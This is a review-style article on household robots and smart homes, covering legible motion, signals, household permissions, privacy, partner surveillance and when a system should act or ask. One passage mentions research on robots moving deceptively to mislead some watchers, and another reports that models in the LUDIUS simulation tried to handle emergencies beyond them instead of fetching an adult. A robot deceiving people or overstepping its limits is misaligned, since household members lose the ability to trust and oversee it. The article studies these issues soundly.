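Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 20 people and paused it halfway through each reach. With direct help, participants could identify the software's guess in 54% of trials, close to chance and to the 0.5 that the formula gives for an ambiguous start. This rose to 96% with moderate exaggeration and 99% with strong exaggeration. On average, participants rated the strong version no better to work with than the moderate one, and some found it too assertive.

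Dragan and Srinivasa's planner optimises a whole path in advance. Liu and colleagues' method scores each small movement as it comes, by comparing how likely the robot would be to make it when heading for the intended object and when heading for the object most easily confused with it. This could suit newer robots that choose one short movement at a time, although the software still needs a list of possible targets.

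### Passing someone in a hallway

Somebody who meets a robot in a hallway needs to know on which side it will pass, and usually doesn't care where it is going. For *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) built a laboratory hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Forty-five people, averaging 22 years old, walked up and down it placing stickers on a board at each end, while a wheeled robot repeatedly came towards them at 0.33 metres per second.

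The researchers compared five ways of steering the robot. One only avoided collisions, one made the robot's destination legible, and one signalled a passing side chosen at random. The other two signalled a side but adapted it to the person's movement. For each encounter, they calculated how long before the closest point the robot and the person were already on course to pass each other with a comfortable gap of at least 0.8 metres.

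When the robot signalled its destination, this happened only 0.08 seconds beforehand, no better than the 0.28 seconds for plain collision avoidance. The destination was obvious, and the clearest way to show it was to drive straight down the hallway into the person's path. One participant felt "about to bump into the robot each time". When the robot signalled a random side, the lead time was 1.22 seconds, and with the better of the two adaptive methods it was 1.63 seconds.

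The adaptive methods also make room for people, so part of their advantage comes from giving way rather than from signalling. Moving to a random side is a cleaner test of signalling, and it also worked well, though participants rated it as less competent than the adaptive methods. Even with the best method, the robot did only 23% of the avoiding and the person did the rest.

In a second study, another 45 people listened to recorded passages through earbuds and answered questions on a phone while they walked. The study compared the two adaptive methods with plain collision avoidance. The adaptive methods again settled the encounter earlier, 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest point, compared with 0.81 seconds for plain avoidance. With the better method, people also changed speed less abruptly. But their ratings of the three methods no longer differed. People may therefore benefit from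 a robot's signals without noticing, and a satisfaction survey might not show it.

Whether distraction changes the value of legible motion is still unclear. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the costs in the formula by a number that grows as people become more distracted, so in their model a distracted person learns less from the same movement. If that number is 4 in the example of the cups, the swing to the left raises the watcher's probability to only 0.55 instead of 0.69. The researchers nevertheless expected legible motion to help distracted people more, because they have less attention to spare for avoiding a collision. Their statistical tests found no difference, but with two groups of 45 and a slow robot, they could easily have missed a modest one.

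### Lights, sounds and words

People predict a robot's next move more reliably from text and speech than from its body motion, at least on video. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people clips of a four-legged robot that was about to turn, start moving, pass a pedestrian or meet one at a crossing. Across the 78 clips, the robot signalled with body motion, lights, speech or text, either alone or in combinations that agreed or conflicted, and in some clips it gave no signal. Each person watched ten clips, predicted the robot's next action from six options, and rated their confidence and their trust in the robot.

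Without a signal, viewers correctly predicted the robot's next action about 14% of the time, roughly the rate expected from random guessing. Accuracy was 44% when the robot leaned, crouched or gestured with its arm, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. Text and speech made the task easy, because "turning left" on the robot's display nearly repeated one of the answer options. The body movements had not been optimised for legibility, so other movements could score higher than 44%.

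People predicted the robot's next action more accurately when it signalled with body motion than when it gave no signal, but they were slightly less confident (4.2 compared with 4.7 on a scale of 1 to 7). Adding a second signal that agreed with an explicit one raised confidence, to about 6.1 when both were explicit, but did not improve accuracy. Differences in trust were not statistically significant. People's ability to predict a robot may therefore be less closely linked to their willingness to rely on it than designers hope.

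Results from video may also overstate how well people understand a robot's signals. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, tested the same signals on 100 people online and 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich. A wheeled robot communicated either through a strip of lights or through a small humanoid mounted on top, which spoke, pointed and turned its head. People found the humanoid's signals easier to interpret in both settings. However, legibility was lower overall in the museum, with the largest drop for the lights, and people there were less confident in their interpretations.

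The robot's lights pulsed red both for an internal error and for a blocked path, so viewers could tell a fault from a request to move something only by the robot's position. Schreiter and colleagues recommend lights for simple states such as an error, and speech combined with gesture for what the robot is about to do.

People in a household can interpret a colour or sound differently from how its designer intended. In *What Does a Meow Mean?*, Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026) developed signals for a robot cat that reminds older people to drink water or take medicine. In an early version, a blue light flashed with the medicine reminder, and all four people who saw it at a senior care home immediately thought it signalled a medical emergency. The team changed the light to red and tested the revised signals online with 315 people over 65.

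Participants typically understood 41% of the messages when the cat used only sounds, 70% when it used only icons on its collar, and 62% when it used both. For the medicine reminder, adding meows to the picture of pills cut accuracy from 85% to 62%. Participants understood purring while somebody stroked the cat with 88% accuracy without a picture, presumably because people already know what a purr means. Extra signals can help people who cannot see or hear well, but they can also distract from a signal that was already clear.

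Speech has an advantage when a robot touches someone, because it can also tell the person what to do, such as take a bite from the spoon. In trials, CoRI, the system that describes planned movements aloud, outperformed scripted phrases most at telling people what to do and at conveying the robot's purpose. To avoid delaying the task, Wang and colleagues had the robot start each movement after the first halfway through the sentence describing it. Spoken descriptions suit slow, planned contact better than a hand moving quickly between cups.

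The researchers ran all of these experiments outside the home, using online videos, laboratories and a museum area screened off to limit distractions. A robot's movements and signals are probably harder to follow in a kitchen with the tap running, and many home hallways are too narrow for a person and a robot to pass each other.

The experiments also lasted only minutes or hours, so they cannot show whether a family would understand a robot's ordinary movements without the exaggeration after a month. Dragan and Srinivasa report preliminary evidence that familiarity helps people predict a robot, but that it helps much less when the robot moves unnaturally.

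### Where legible motion fails

Several people may watch the same robot from different places. A sideways swing of the robot's hand that is obvious from across the table is hard to see from the end of the table, where the hand seems mainly to come closer or move away. *Legibot* (2024), a planner for service robots, favours routes within a person's field of view instead of assuming that the person sees the whole path. Such routes are harder to find when two people face different ways.

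*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) adds watchers whose interests conflict with the robot's task, so the robot may need to inform one person while avoiding or misleading another. A parent might want this from a robot hiding a birthday present, but a household has less reason to trust what a robot's movements seem to show if the robot can move deceptively.

A robot's movement is a weaker signal of its goal when similar objects are close together. If there are ten identical mugs on a shelf instead of two cups on a table, and the movement has an excess cost of 0.2 for one mug and 1.0 for each of the others, the probability a watcher assigns to the right mug rises from 0.1 to only about 0.2. For a mug in the middle of a row, Dragan and Srinivasa found that the straight path is already the most legible, because any swing suggests one of its neighbours. To make the goal clear, the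 planner may also send the hand closer to an obstacle than people expect, which would not be worth the risk near a hot pan.

The formula also divides the watcher's belief only among goals the watcher has thought of. If the robot is reaching past both cups to wipe up a spill that the person hasn't noticed, that goal has a prior probability of zero, and no movement can raise it. New owners are especially likely to have this problem because they don't yet know what the robot can do. Telling them the goal in a few words would help more than a better path.

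A robot arm can move clearly towards the wrong object. Liu and colleagues did not test cases in which the software was confident but wrong, and they warn that legible help could make such errors harder for the user to ignore. The user might notice the mistake sooner, but the arm would also be taking more control just when the user needed to correct it.

A robot's signals can contradict each other. When the four-legged robot leaned one way and its display or lights indicated the other, viewers were less confident than when the signals agreed, but no less confident than when there was no signal. Generating the lights, speech and movement from a single plan would prevent some contradictions, but it would not help when a robot does two things at once. If a humanoid turns its head towards the door while its hand moves towards the cups, both signals may be accurate, but the person at the table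 still has to work out which one to act on.

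## Behaviour that suits the household and respects who may decide

A person may see at once that a robot is reaching for the left cup and still want it to stop, because a guest has not finished drinking from that cup. Such objections concern social accountability.

In the Nottingham workshops, one participant objected to Donald's windows opening while nobody was home, "regardless how hot it is". Others mentioned traffic noise when someone is trying to listen to something, and the big bees outside. The same good reason for opening the window applies in all these cases, but to behave appropriately, the house would also need information about the absence of people, the listener or the bees.

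A programmer could add a rule that windows stay shut when nobody is home. But another participant pointed out that it depends on the window, since a small one on an upper floor may be safe to leave open. The list of exceptions has no obvious end, and people often think of an exception only after something has gone wrong.

Participants objected to voice shopping for a different reason. The system might accept an order from a child that would have been fine from a parent. They imagined five-year-olds, alone in the house, shouting for chocolate and popcorn, and the system answering "OK" and placing the order. One participant recalled children who had spent hundreds of pounds on apps because a parent left an iPad out, and said the system should identify who will pay.

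A home system has to suit the situation and respect the different rights of the people in the home. Parents may decide what a young child eats. Partners usually have an equal say over the heating. A guest may turn on a lamp but not watch the doorbell camera. Whoever pays for the groceries has a say in the order, even when they are out. These rights can conflict, for example when a teenager wants to spend her own money on food that her parents have banned.

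### From a spoken request to a decision

Developers represent these rights with accounts, roles and permissions. An account links a person to services and a means of payment. A role, such as owner, child or guest, is a ready-made set of permissions. A permission allows a particular action, sometimes only in certain rooms or at certain times.

*Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) arranges permissions as a tree. The home automation branch covers viewing a device's status, controlling lights and the thermostat, and unlocking doors, while the camera branch covers watching the live feed and recording. People decide on a broad category before the actions under it, and the system does not grant any permission they skip. In LACE, a system presented in *Say What You Mean* (2025), the homeowner instead describes in ordinary language who may do what.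 Software converts this description into formal rules, and the system checks requests that guests submit.

Suppose a seven-year-old in the kitchen says "order chocolate and popcorn" while her father is upstairs. A careful system might handle the request like this:

1. The smart speaker converts the recording into text.
2. It compares the voice with samples that the family recorded earlier. If one is close enough, it attributes the request to that person, and otherwise to an unknown speaker.
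3. It looks up the girl's role, which is "child".
4. It works out what she is asking for, which is a food purchase of about £5.
5. It checks her permissions. Children in this home may suggest food, but only a parent may spend money.
6. It checks for anything unusual about the situation, such as a nut allergy or a party that her father has asked it to prepare for.
7. It sends her father the proposed order and tells the girl that it has asked him.

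A robot that handles belongings also needs to know whose they are. *COOL* (2026) describes a robot that learns this partly by observing how people interact with objects. In an office, it received commands such as "Go to Simba's ball" and reached the right object in at least nine of ten runs on each of five tasks. However, a robot can know that a bicycle belongs to one sister without knowing whether the other may borrow it.

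Mistakes in identifying who is speaking affect every later step. Suppose the system takes a child's voice for a parent's once in every 50 requests. A child who asks for sweets every day would succeed about seven times a year. The manufacturer could require a closer match, but then the system would turn away parents more often, for instance when they have a cold. It makes more sense to require stronger proof when the stakes are higher, so that a rough match is enough for turning on a lamp but a purchase needs approval on the payer's phone.

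Robots that move around a home have similar trouble. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), a trial of robots in family homes, five families noted problems with how the robot sensed the situation or who was present. One family ate dinner on the patio for several nights, which made it hard for the robot to give its reminders about phone use at meals. Rules that depend on a room can fail when a family changes where it does things.

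A system can also recognise everyone correctly and still shut out the wrong person. *It becomes more of an abstract idea, this privacy* (Kraemer, Chalhoub and colleagues, 2023) describes a mother and daughter who set a smart speaker to respond only to the daughter's voice, so that her brother could not use it. The father was not there when they did this. When he later thought of adding a music service for his daughter, the speaker did not respond to him, and he did not know why.

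### What people expect of cohabitants and guests

Guests have no account or recorded voice, so most systems treat them as unknown users. In *Further Exploring Communal Technology Use in Smart Homes*, Kraemer, Lyngs and colleagues (2020) asked 850 UK residents how an imagined couple should accommodate visitors when parts of their smart home worked only through the couple's phones. About 37% would make the system usable without a phone, and 35% would ask the guests what they preferred. Another 17% saw no need to give guests access, and 11% would connect the guests' phones to the system.

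The answers also depended on who was visiting, so a single guest role would not capture the differences. Most respondents (59%) did not want colleagues to have access. For visiting parents, the most common choice was to ask them what they would like. Some respondents thought nieces and nephews were too young to trust with the system.

Respondents agreed more strongly that people who bring home a voice assistant should tell everyone they live with than that they should consult everyone or make sure everyone understands it. They expected partners to consult each other and share access, but were less sure about housemates, and only 54% would let housemates use the assistant. Many judged by location, since a speaker in a bedroom is probably personal and one in the living room is probably shared. A system could also use its location as a clue, though it would sometimes be wrong.

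The respondents were keener on technology than most people, and they were describing what others ought to do. Their answers are therefore better evidence of what they consider good manners than of how people behave at home.

### How families use roles and rules

The 2023 study recruited six UK households to take part for at least six months each. One withdrew because of illness before receiving its new devices. The others chose devices worth several hundred pounds, such as smart speakers, cameras and lights, and kept them afterwards. The researchers visited regularly, and their final data included 47 interviews and 13 diaries.

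The central finding is that families use roles and rules to explain household order, not to create it. Their habits came first, and people mentioned a role or rule when something needed explaining. In most software, by contrast, someone must be made the administrator before the system lets them do certain things.

For example, Jaco had installed his family's security cameras and got used to checking the recordings, although he and his wife Rosa had never agreed that this was his job. Rosa did the daily checks when his phone broke but otherwise left them to him, and described hers as a "secondary role". One night his phone kept buzzing and she asked whether he had a second wife. "It's Arlo," he said, meaning the camera app, and she accepted that. His role of watching the cameras explained behaviour that would otherwise have looked odd.

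Jaco could hand over the job easily because he had put the app on Rosa's phone. In another family, the software gave the father more control than the mother, though both wanted an equal say. They could not get the family accounts to work, so most of the services they paid for ended up linked to his account. Their camera app also offered more settings on his phone than on hers. "Again it's me ruling all of the apps, isn't it?" he said.

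Kraemer and colleagues conclude that access controls should let people take on and change roles as they go, instead of fixing them in advance. This suits lights and music, and families who get on well, which are the kind the researchers set out to study. It is riskier for purchases, door locks and cameras. A child's spending limit has to hold when no adult is there to negotiate, and a fixed rule can protect someone who would lose an informal argument.

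### What household members learn about each other

People who share a system learn things about each other that they would not otherwise know. In *Living with Interpersonal Data*, Goulden, Tolmie and colleagues use "interpersonal data" to mean data that a group generates and its members can see. In two UK studies in 2014 and 2015, they collected browsing histories, phone locations and household sensor readings, then asked families to interpret the data together.

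One couple found links to a betting site in the history of a laptop they shared with their ten-year-old son. The father quickly said they were pop-up adverts from the boy's games. His wife accepted this because she knew her husband placed a £1 bet each week on his phone. He then said the boy had visited some football sites too. The laptop's history did not show who had visited the sites, so the parents decided this themselves, without asking their son.

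The same couple saw that a location app had placed the father at a hotel for an entire working day. They concluded that his phone had probably lost its signal as his bus passed the hotel. A suspicious partner might have taken the error as proof of an affair. Goulden and colleagues argue that no system could reliably separate sensitive data from harmless data, because the difference depends on what a family already knows and fears.

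In a home with motion sensors, a mother realised she could now see when her daughter had gone to the toilet, and felt "a sense of invasion". Her husband replied that they had always been able to tell, because the girl left the toilet roll on the floor. But the girl could pick up the roll if she wanted privacy, and she cannot easily avoid a sensor. A robot with cameras makes privacy even harder to keep, and parents in two of the families in *Designing Robots for Families* worried about young children undressing in shared rooms.

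People often handle such knowledge discreetly, by choosing not to look or not to mention what they have seen. Home systems can undermine this discretion by disclosing information unprompted, even if only to explain what they are doing. "The heating is on because Anna got home at 2 pm" explains the heating, but it also reveals to Anna's parents that she left school early. "The heating is on because someone is home" explains it just as well without revealing that. An explanation should therefore include no more about other people than the listener needs.

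### When one partner uses the home to control another

Discretion does not protect people from someone who wants to watch them. Krämer (2022), in *Empowering Privacy in the Connected Home*, cites a businessman convicted after he spied on his estranged wife through a wall-mounted iPad. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) summarises research on surveillance by partners, which found that abusers often have access to shared accounts and to the other person's phone, and that their misuse of connected home devices relies heavily on audio and video.

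Permissions do little to stop this, because the abuser may own the account. An owner who checks the hallway camera ten times a day is using the system as its permissions allow. A detailed record of who opened which door and when would help a family understand its house, but it would also help an abuser track someone.

Refuge, the UK's largest specialist domestic abuse charity, reports a 78% rise in referrals for technology-facilitated and economic abuse in the year to March 2026. The figure includes cases such as debts from car finance, so it does not measure how much smart-home abuse has grown. Pickering's *When technology hurts* gives more direct evidence from interviews with 15 disabled women whom Refuge had supported. One described cameras in every room, listening devices and smart technology throughout her home.

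Many people would not recognise this kind of abuse. In a YouGov poll for Refuge, 42% of UK adults had heard nothing about abusers using technology such as smart devices to monitor or control someone, and only 6% knew a lot. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* warns support workers not to assume that a survivor is safe just because nobody else is in the room.

Designers could make a camera alert everyone in the room when somebody is watching remotely, and let any adult there switch it off without the owner's password. A burglar could also switch it off, and an abuser would notice that it was off and might retaliate. But these measures would still help people who do not know that someone is watching them.

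### Teaching a robot what is appropriate

Researchers often teach robots appropriate behaviour from pictures that people have rated. *Mind the Context* (2026) uses 1,000 pictures of homes and 1,000 of offices, each containing a robot. For each picture, people scored nine actions, such as vacuuming, carrying warm food or starting a conversation, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Each picture had about three sets of scores, which the researchers averaged. A model then learned to predict the nine averages for new pictures.

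Averages can hide strong objections. If two people rate the appropriateness of vacuuming as 5 and a third, who might be trying to sleep on the sofa, rates it as 1, the average is 3.7, which looks fairly appropriate. *StARS* (2026) tries to predict what each person would find appropriate, using methods from recommender systems that suggest films based on earlier ratings. This needs some ratings from the household, which a new robot will not have.

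General-purpose AI models can judge a scene without this special training. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let such models control a simulated robot through 750 episodes of household life. In one episode, a man tells the robot that a blue cup contains wine, and a young child then asks for it, thinking it is juice. To pass, the robot has to move the cup as well as refuse, because the cup is still within her reach.

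OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, passing 83.5% of the episodes. Its score fell to 77% in a set of episodes about requests that affect several people, where every model had trouble. Six leading models averaged 87% for remembering facts about people but only 66% for keeping track of what each person knows. For example, if one resident has thrown out a rotten apple and another later asks for it, the robot should explain that the apple is gone.

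The test made the robot's job easier by telling the model who was speaking. The researchers also wrote each episode to have one appropriate outcome. Another AI model marked the replies that needed interpretation, and it agreed with most of the human markers on about 90% of the points sampled. The marking was therefore reliable, but other families might still disagree with the researchers about the right outcome.

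### How often people agree with a model, and with each other

In *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 100 participants written descriptions, in Chinese, of situations facing a companion robot at home. Each participant judged about 40 of the 210 situations, marking the robot's options as appropriate or inappropriate and picking the one they preferred.

| | Random choice | GPT-5.6 Sol |
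|---|---|---|
| Matched the person's first choice | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Person had marked it appropriate | 48.4% | 81.5% |
| Person had marked it inappropriate | 37.3% | 11.7% |

People disagreed with each other so much that a robot that always picked the most popular answer would have matched only 49% of first choices, so a 41% match is less poor than it sounds. People also changed their own answers. When participants saw one situation a second time, 56 of 99 changed their first choice.

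The share of unwelcome choices is a better test of a household robot than the share of perfect ones, because most people will forgive a robot for sitting quietly nearby when they would have liked comforting words. If 11.7% of its choices were unwelcome, a robot that made ten such decisions a day would do something unwanted about once a day. That assumes everyday decisions are as hard as those in the study, but many would be easier, since the researchers deliberately included situations with competing cues.

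### Cultural differences and house rules

Language models are much less accurate about how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The survey covered everyday human behaviour, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, in different situations. On average, the models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half.

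The models were also poor at judging which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Their average correlation with the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking. When no society was named, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. A robot that relies on such a model might therefore follow the model's estimate of American norms in a home elsewhere.

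Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, studied whom a robot should help first. In one scenario, it could comfort either a child or a grandparent, leaving the other distressed for the night. The language models they tested reflected national differences nearly twice as well in Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese. But these were older models, such as GPT-4o, and the researchers took the national preferences from an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, which may be a poor guide to whom a robot should comfort first.

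In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025), Chinese and Belgian participants judged touch gestures that a language model had generated for their own culture or the other one. Their judgements differed significantly, which suggests that a gesture suited to one culture may break the norms of another.

A family can tell a robot the household's rules instead of relying on the model's cultural knowledge. Kim and colleagues tested this by reversing some norms, for instance asking the robot to serve children before elders. With the norms reversed, models passed 56 of the 57 cases they had passed under the original norms.

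*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) reports much less encouraging results from testing ten models on 8,707 AI-generated household scenes. In each scene, the models chose between actions that favoured different values, such as mopping up a slippery spill or comforting a woman crying beside it. Without instructions on which value to prioritise, the models favoured safety and accommodating people's routines, and often neglected privacy. When the researchers told them to prioritise a value that went against these preferences, the models chose the wrong action about 80% of the time.

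The two studies used different models, but their instructions also differed. Unlike "serve the children first", "put privacy first" doesn't name an action, so the model has to work out which action protects privacy. Han and colleagues found that models struggled with this. Until models improve, a family should probably tell its robot to stay out of the bathroom when the door is shut, rather than just to respect people's privacy.

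### Whether a system can act as a responsible person would

The Nottingham researchers concluded that a home system should act the way people would expect a responsible human to act. One participant said that it is easy to make a house that can do something, but much harder to make one that works out whether it should.

Current models meet part of this standard. When they know who is speaking and what the house rules are, they usually choose something acceptable. They also handle unclear instructions fairly well, averaging about 88% in LUDIUS. This matters because a robot, like a responsible babysitter, does not need to know in advance whether the children may have popcorn if it can ask.

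They fall short in judging when a problem is beyond them. The most common safety failure in LUDIUS was trying to handle an emergency that the robot could not manage instead of fetching a responsible adult who was at home. Outside a simulation, the robot also has to work out who is speaking, and some of its otherwise good decisions will be wrong because it has misidentified the person.

A responsible person also refuses some requests from the person in charge. Most babysitters would object if a husband asked them to report whom his wife had spoken to that day. An AI model might refuse too, but its refusal would not protect the wife if the husband could watch the robot's recordings in its app.

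## Choosing the right moment and fitting in with routines

A household can approve of everything a system does and still object to its timing. Participants in the Nottingham workshops raised this problem about both the present moment and patterns that last for weeks.

One participant imagined coming home with 15 shopping bags and hearing a voice ask whether he had bought carrots. He said it would make him angry, because no person who could see the bags would ask. Another pointed out that nobody needs to hear about buying a new car while driving. A third said that information should come when people can act on it. By that standard, the system should ask about carrots while he is still in the supermarket, not just wait until his hands are free.

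Some messages are embarrassing when visitors are present, even if the system speaks quietly. One participant suggested that the house could ask to talk in another room before giving health advice, as a tactful friend would.

Good timing can also depend on what is happening over several weeks. One participant imagined eating junk food to get through a stretch of 60-hour working weeks. Advice about vegetables would only make her more miserable, even on a quiet evening alone. The system would have to know about her long hours in order to stay silent, and notice when they ended in order to become useful again.

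### Schedules, calendars and sensors

A system can get this knowledge from a schedule that people set, from their calendars or from sensors.

A schedule lets people state directly what they want, but they have to write it and keep it up to date. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, studied 16 people with ordinary thermostats, half of which were programmable. One man often waited up to two hours for his home to cool down, but had never worked out the button marked "PRG". Many programmable models allowed only one pattern for weekdays and another for weekends, which suits few households. Clock times are also a poor match for what people have in mind. A workshop participant wanted things done "right before I go to bed", and a system can only do that if it can tell when she is about to go.

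A system can use a shared calendar to learn about upcoming events, such as guests on Friday or a month of late shifts. The calendar is probably the best source for a temporary pattern, because the entries often show when the pattern will end. But people don't write down a sick day or a friend who drops by, and "Sam, 7 pm" could mean dinner at home or across town.

Sensors need no upkeep and can detect what is happening now, but they don't record the reasons for people's behaviour. Ten late evenings in a row look the same whether someone has a deadline or a new job. A sensible system would use sensors to detect current activity and calendars to identify exceptions to the routine, and would give priority to anything people have set up themselves.

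### What the Nest learned, and what it missed

The Nest thermostat, released in the United States in late 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat there to use machine learning. It cost $249, while programmable thermostats cost $30 to $40. Its Auto-Schedule feature recorded when people changed the temperature, built a weekly schedule from those changes in about a week, and kept revising it. Its Auto-Away feature used a motion sensor in the wall unit. After about two hours without movement, the Nest treated the home as empty and switched to an energy-saving temperature.

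Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought a Nest. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. Most people liked the device, mainly for its looks and phone app. Nine participants, many of whom kept regular hours or steady temperatures, said the learning feature remembered their settings well enough, while eight said it worked badly.

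One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat. His Nest thermostat added the change to his schedule. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Another participant called the Nest "arrogant" because it overrode a temperature chosen for that evening. The first Nest gave one adjustment too much weight and the second gave one too little, so making the device learn faster or slower would have helped one household but made things worse for the other.

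People also could not tell what the Nest was learning from. One wondered whether it had finished learning, and whether it could predict his return or only react to it. Another deleted some temporary changes from the schedule, found that the Nest had stopped learning, and assumed it was his fault.

Wrong guesses about the device wasted effort and energy. Auto-Away came on while a man who lived alone was working at home, and it let the temperature rise to about 80°F (27°C). He turned the feature off, but still walked past the thermostat every hour for six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in his empty home. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away wasted energy at some point by failing to come on when everyone was out.

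These buyers were mostly affluent men with technical skills and an interest in gadgets. The sample provides little evidence of how common the problems were, but if these buyers were confused, most other people probably would be too.

### Homes with several people

The Nest's learning was harder to understand in shared homes, because the device recorded that somebody had changed the temperature but not who or why. If one person sets it to 19°C and another to 23°C, a schedule that follows the latest change will swing between the two, while an average of 21°C may suit neither. A participant who lived with two other people wondered how the Nest would treat everyone's adjustments. Another thought his family chose wasteful temperatures and did not want the Nest to learn from them, so he set the schedule by hand, which kept it stable but excluded their choices.

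Yang and Newman mostly interviewed the person who had bought the Nest and spoke to a second user in only four homes. They noticed that other occupants often used it like the old thermostat, so the device was learning from people who may not have known they were teaching it.

Yang and Newman proposed "exception flagging", in which the system learns from ordinary adjustments but lets people mark the ones it should ignore. A single button for this would have solved the problem of the visiting daughter. But people don't always know at the time that a change is temporary, and Yang and Newman could not say when it would be best to ask them about it afterwards.

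### A year later

For their 2014 paper, Yang and colleagues went back to nine of the households 12 to 21 months after they installed the Nest. Many participants had not looked at their schedule or energy records for six months or more. One said he had faith in the device because it was "a computerized thing" and lit up when he put his hand near it.

When the researchers asked households to check their Nest thermostats, people in four of the nine found that the Nest was not doing what they had believed. The man who lived alone normally let his home warm up to 85°F (29°C) during the day, but his "away" setting was 80°F, so when he left for the weekend he was paying to keep an empty home cooler than usual. One couple believed that their two thermostats adjusted to their needs, but discovered that one of them had no schedule.

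People have little reason to check a system that fits their routine well, so they may not notice when the routine has changed and the system is still following the old one. Yang and colleagues suggested letting schedules expire, or having the system offer a better schedule, with an estimate of the saving, that people could accept with a tap.

### What has changed in current thermostats

The current Nest can ask before it changes the schedule. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* lists three settings: "Automatic" changes the schedule and notifies the owner of what changed, "Suggestions" asks the owner to accept or reject each change, and "Off" leaves the schedule alone. A cheaper model, described in Google's *Nest thermostat temperature schedules*, only makes suggestions.

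Two other changes address complaints from 2012. When someone adjusts the temperature, a message says that the thermostat is learning from the adjustment. The system can also use a phone's location alongside the motion sensor, which should help when somebody spends the day in a room the sensor does not cover.

For a change of routine, Google recommends a reset that permanently erases the learned temperature preferences. This suits a lasting change, such as a new job, better than a two-week visit, and the instructions don't describe a way to keep the device from learning from a single adjustment. Turning off learning may also do less than people expect, because a separate setting controls temperature changes triggered by people's presence. Whether owners now understand the device any better is not clear from the help pages, which only describe its features.

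### Acting, asking or waiting

The system asks about every schedule change under "Suggestions" and about none under "Automatic". A system could instead decide each time whether to ask, using a rule that Horvitz (1999) of Microsoft Research set out in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the computer can take the next step.

The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Horvitz illustrated it with LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment if it was high.

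Suppose a home robot sees papers spread over the dining table an hour before dinner and could clear them away. Let p be the probability that the family wants this. Clearing the papers is worth +10 if they do and −20 if they don't, since someone may have spent the afternoon sorting them. Asking costs 1 for the interruption, and the robot then clears the table only if the answer is yes. Waiting is worth 0. The expected values are:

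- Act: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- Ask: 10p − 1
- Wait: 0

Asking is better than waiting when 10p is more than 1, which means p is above 0.1. Acting is better than asking when 30p − 20 is more than 10p − 1, which means p is above 0.95. The robot should ask unless it is almost certain either way, because a mistake does much more harm than a question.

Now suppose that visitors are sitting at the table and interrupting their conversation with a question carries a penalty of 6. Asking is then worth 10p − 6, so it beats waiting only when p is above 0.6. Acting beats asking when p is above 0.7.

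| Probability that the action is wanted | No visitors | Visitors present |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | Ask | Wait |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.7 to 0.95 | Ask | Act |
| Above 0.95 | Act | Act |

In the second row the robot keeps quiet in front of guests, as most hosts would want. In the fourth row, where p is 0.8, a robot that would have asked the family when they were alone now removes the papers without asking, and it will be wrong one time in five. A higher cost of asking therefore makes the robot more likely to act without asking, although the workshop participants wanted to hear about an action before it happened. If the cost of asking rises above about 6.7, the robot never asks.

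### Making the rule behave better around guests

One problem is that the example raises only the penalty for asking. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action also does more harm when someone is concentrating on something else, and the same is surely true when a robot grabs papers that guests are reading. If the penalty for the mistake is 40 instead of 20, the robot should act without asking only if p is above 0.85.

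Designers can also make the question less disruptive. A silent message to the host's phone might count as a disruption of 2, compared with 6 for a spoken question, and the robot would then ask whenever p was between 0.2 and 0.9. The robot could also wait to ask until the guests have left. If the delay reduces the benefit of a clear table from 10 to 8 and the later question counts as a disruption of 1, then at a p of 0.8 asking later is worth 5.4, compared with 4 for acting now and 2 for asking aloud now.

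LookOut used a simple form of this delay. Horvitz found that people spent more time on longer emails before they wanted help with scheduling, so the program waited longer when the message was longer. If the user didn't answer its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. When it couldn't identify a date, it showed the likely week and left the rest to the user. A home robot could similarly stack the papers at one end of the table, which helps a little if the family wants the table clear and does little harm if they don't.

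The rule also depends on an accurate p. If the robot estimates 0.96 but is right in only 80% of such cases, it will act, for an average value of 4, when asking would have given 7. The values are guesses too, and they can differ between the person who left the papers out and the person who is cooking dinner. LookOut let users set the values or the two thresholds, but that is easier on one person's computer than in a shared kitchen.

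### How often proactive robots guess right

Recent experiments show that robots can learn a routine quickly but still make many wrong guesses. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) recorded one person having breakfast at a desk on five days. A helpful robot would bring the cereal and milk, put both away, remove the bowl and throw out a used wipe without being asked. An AI model watched the recordings and chose one of these tasks, or none, every second.

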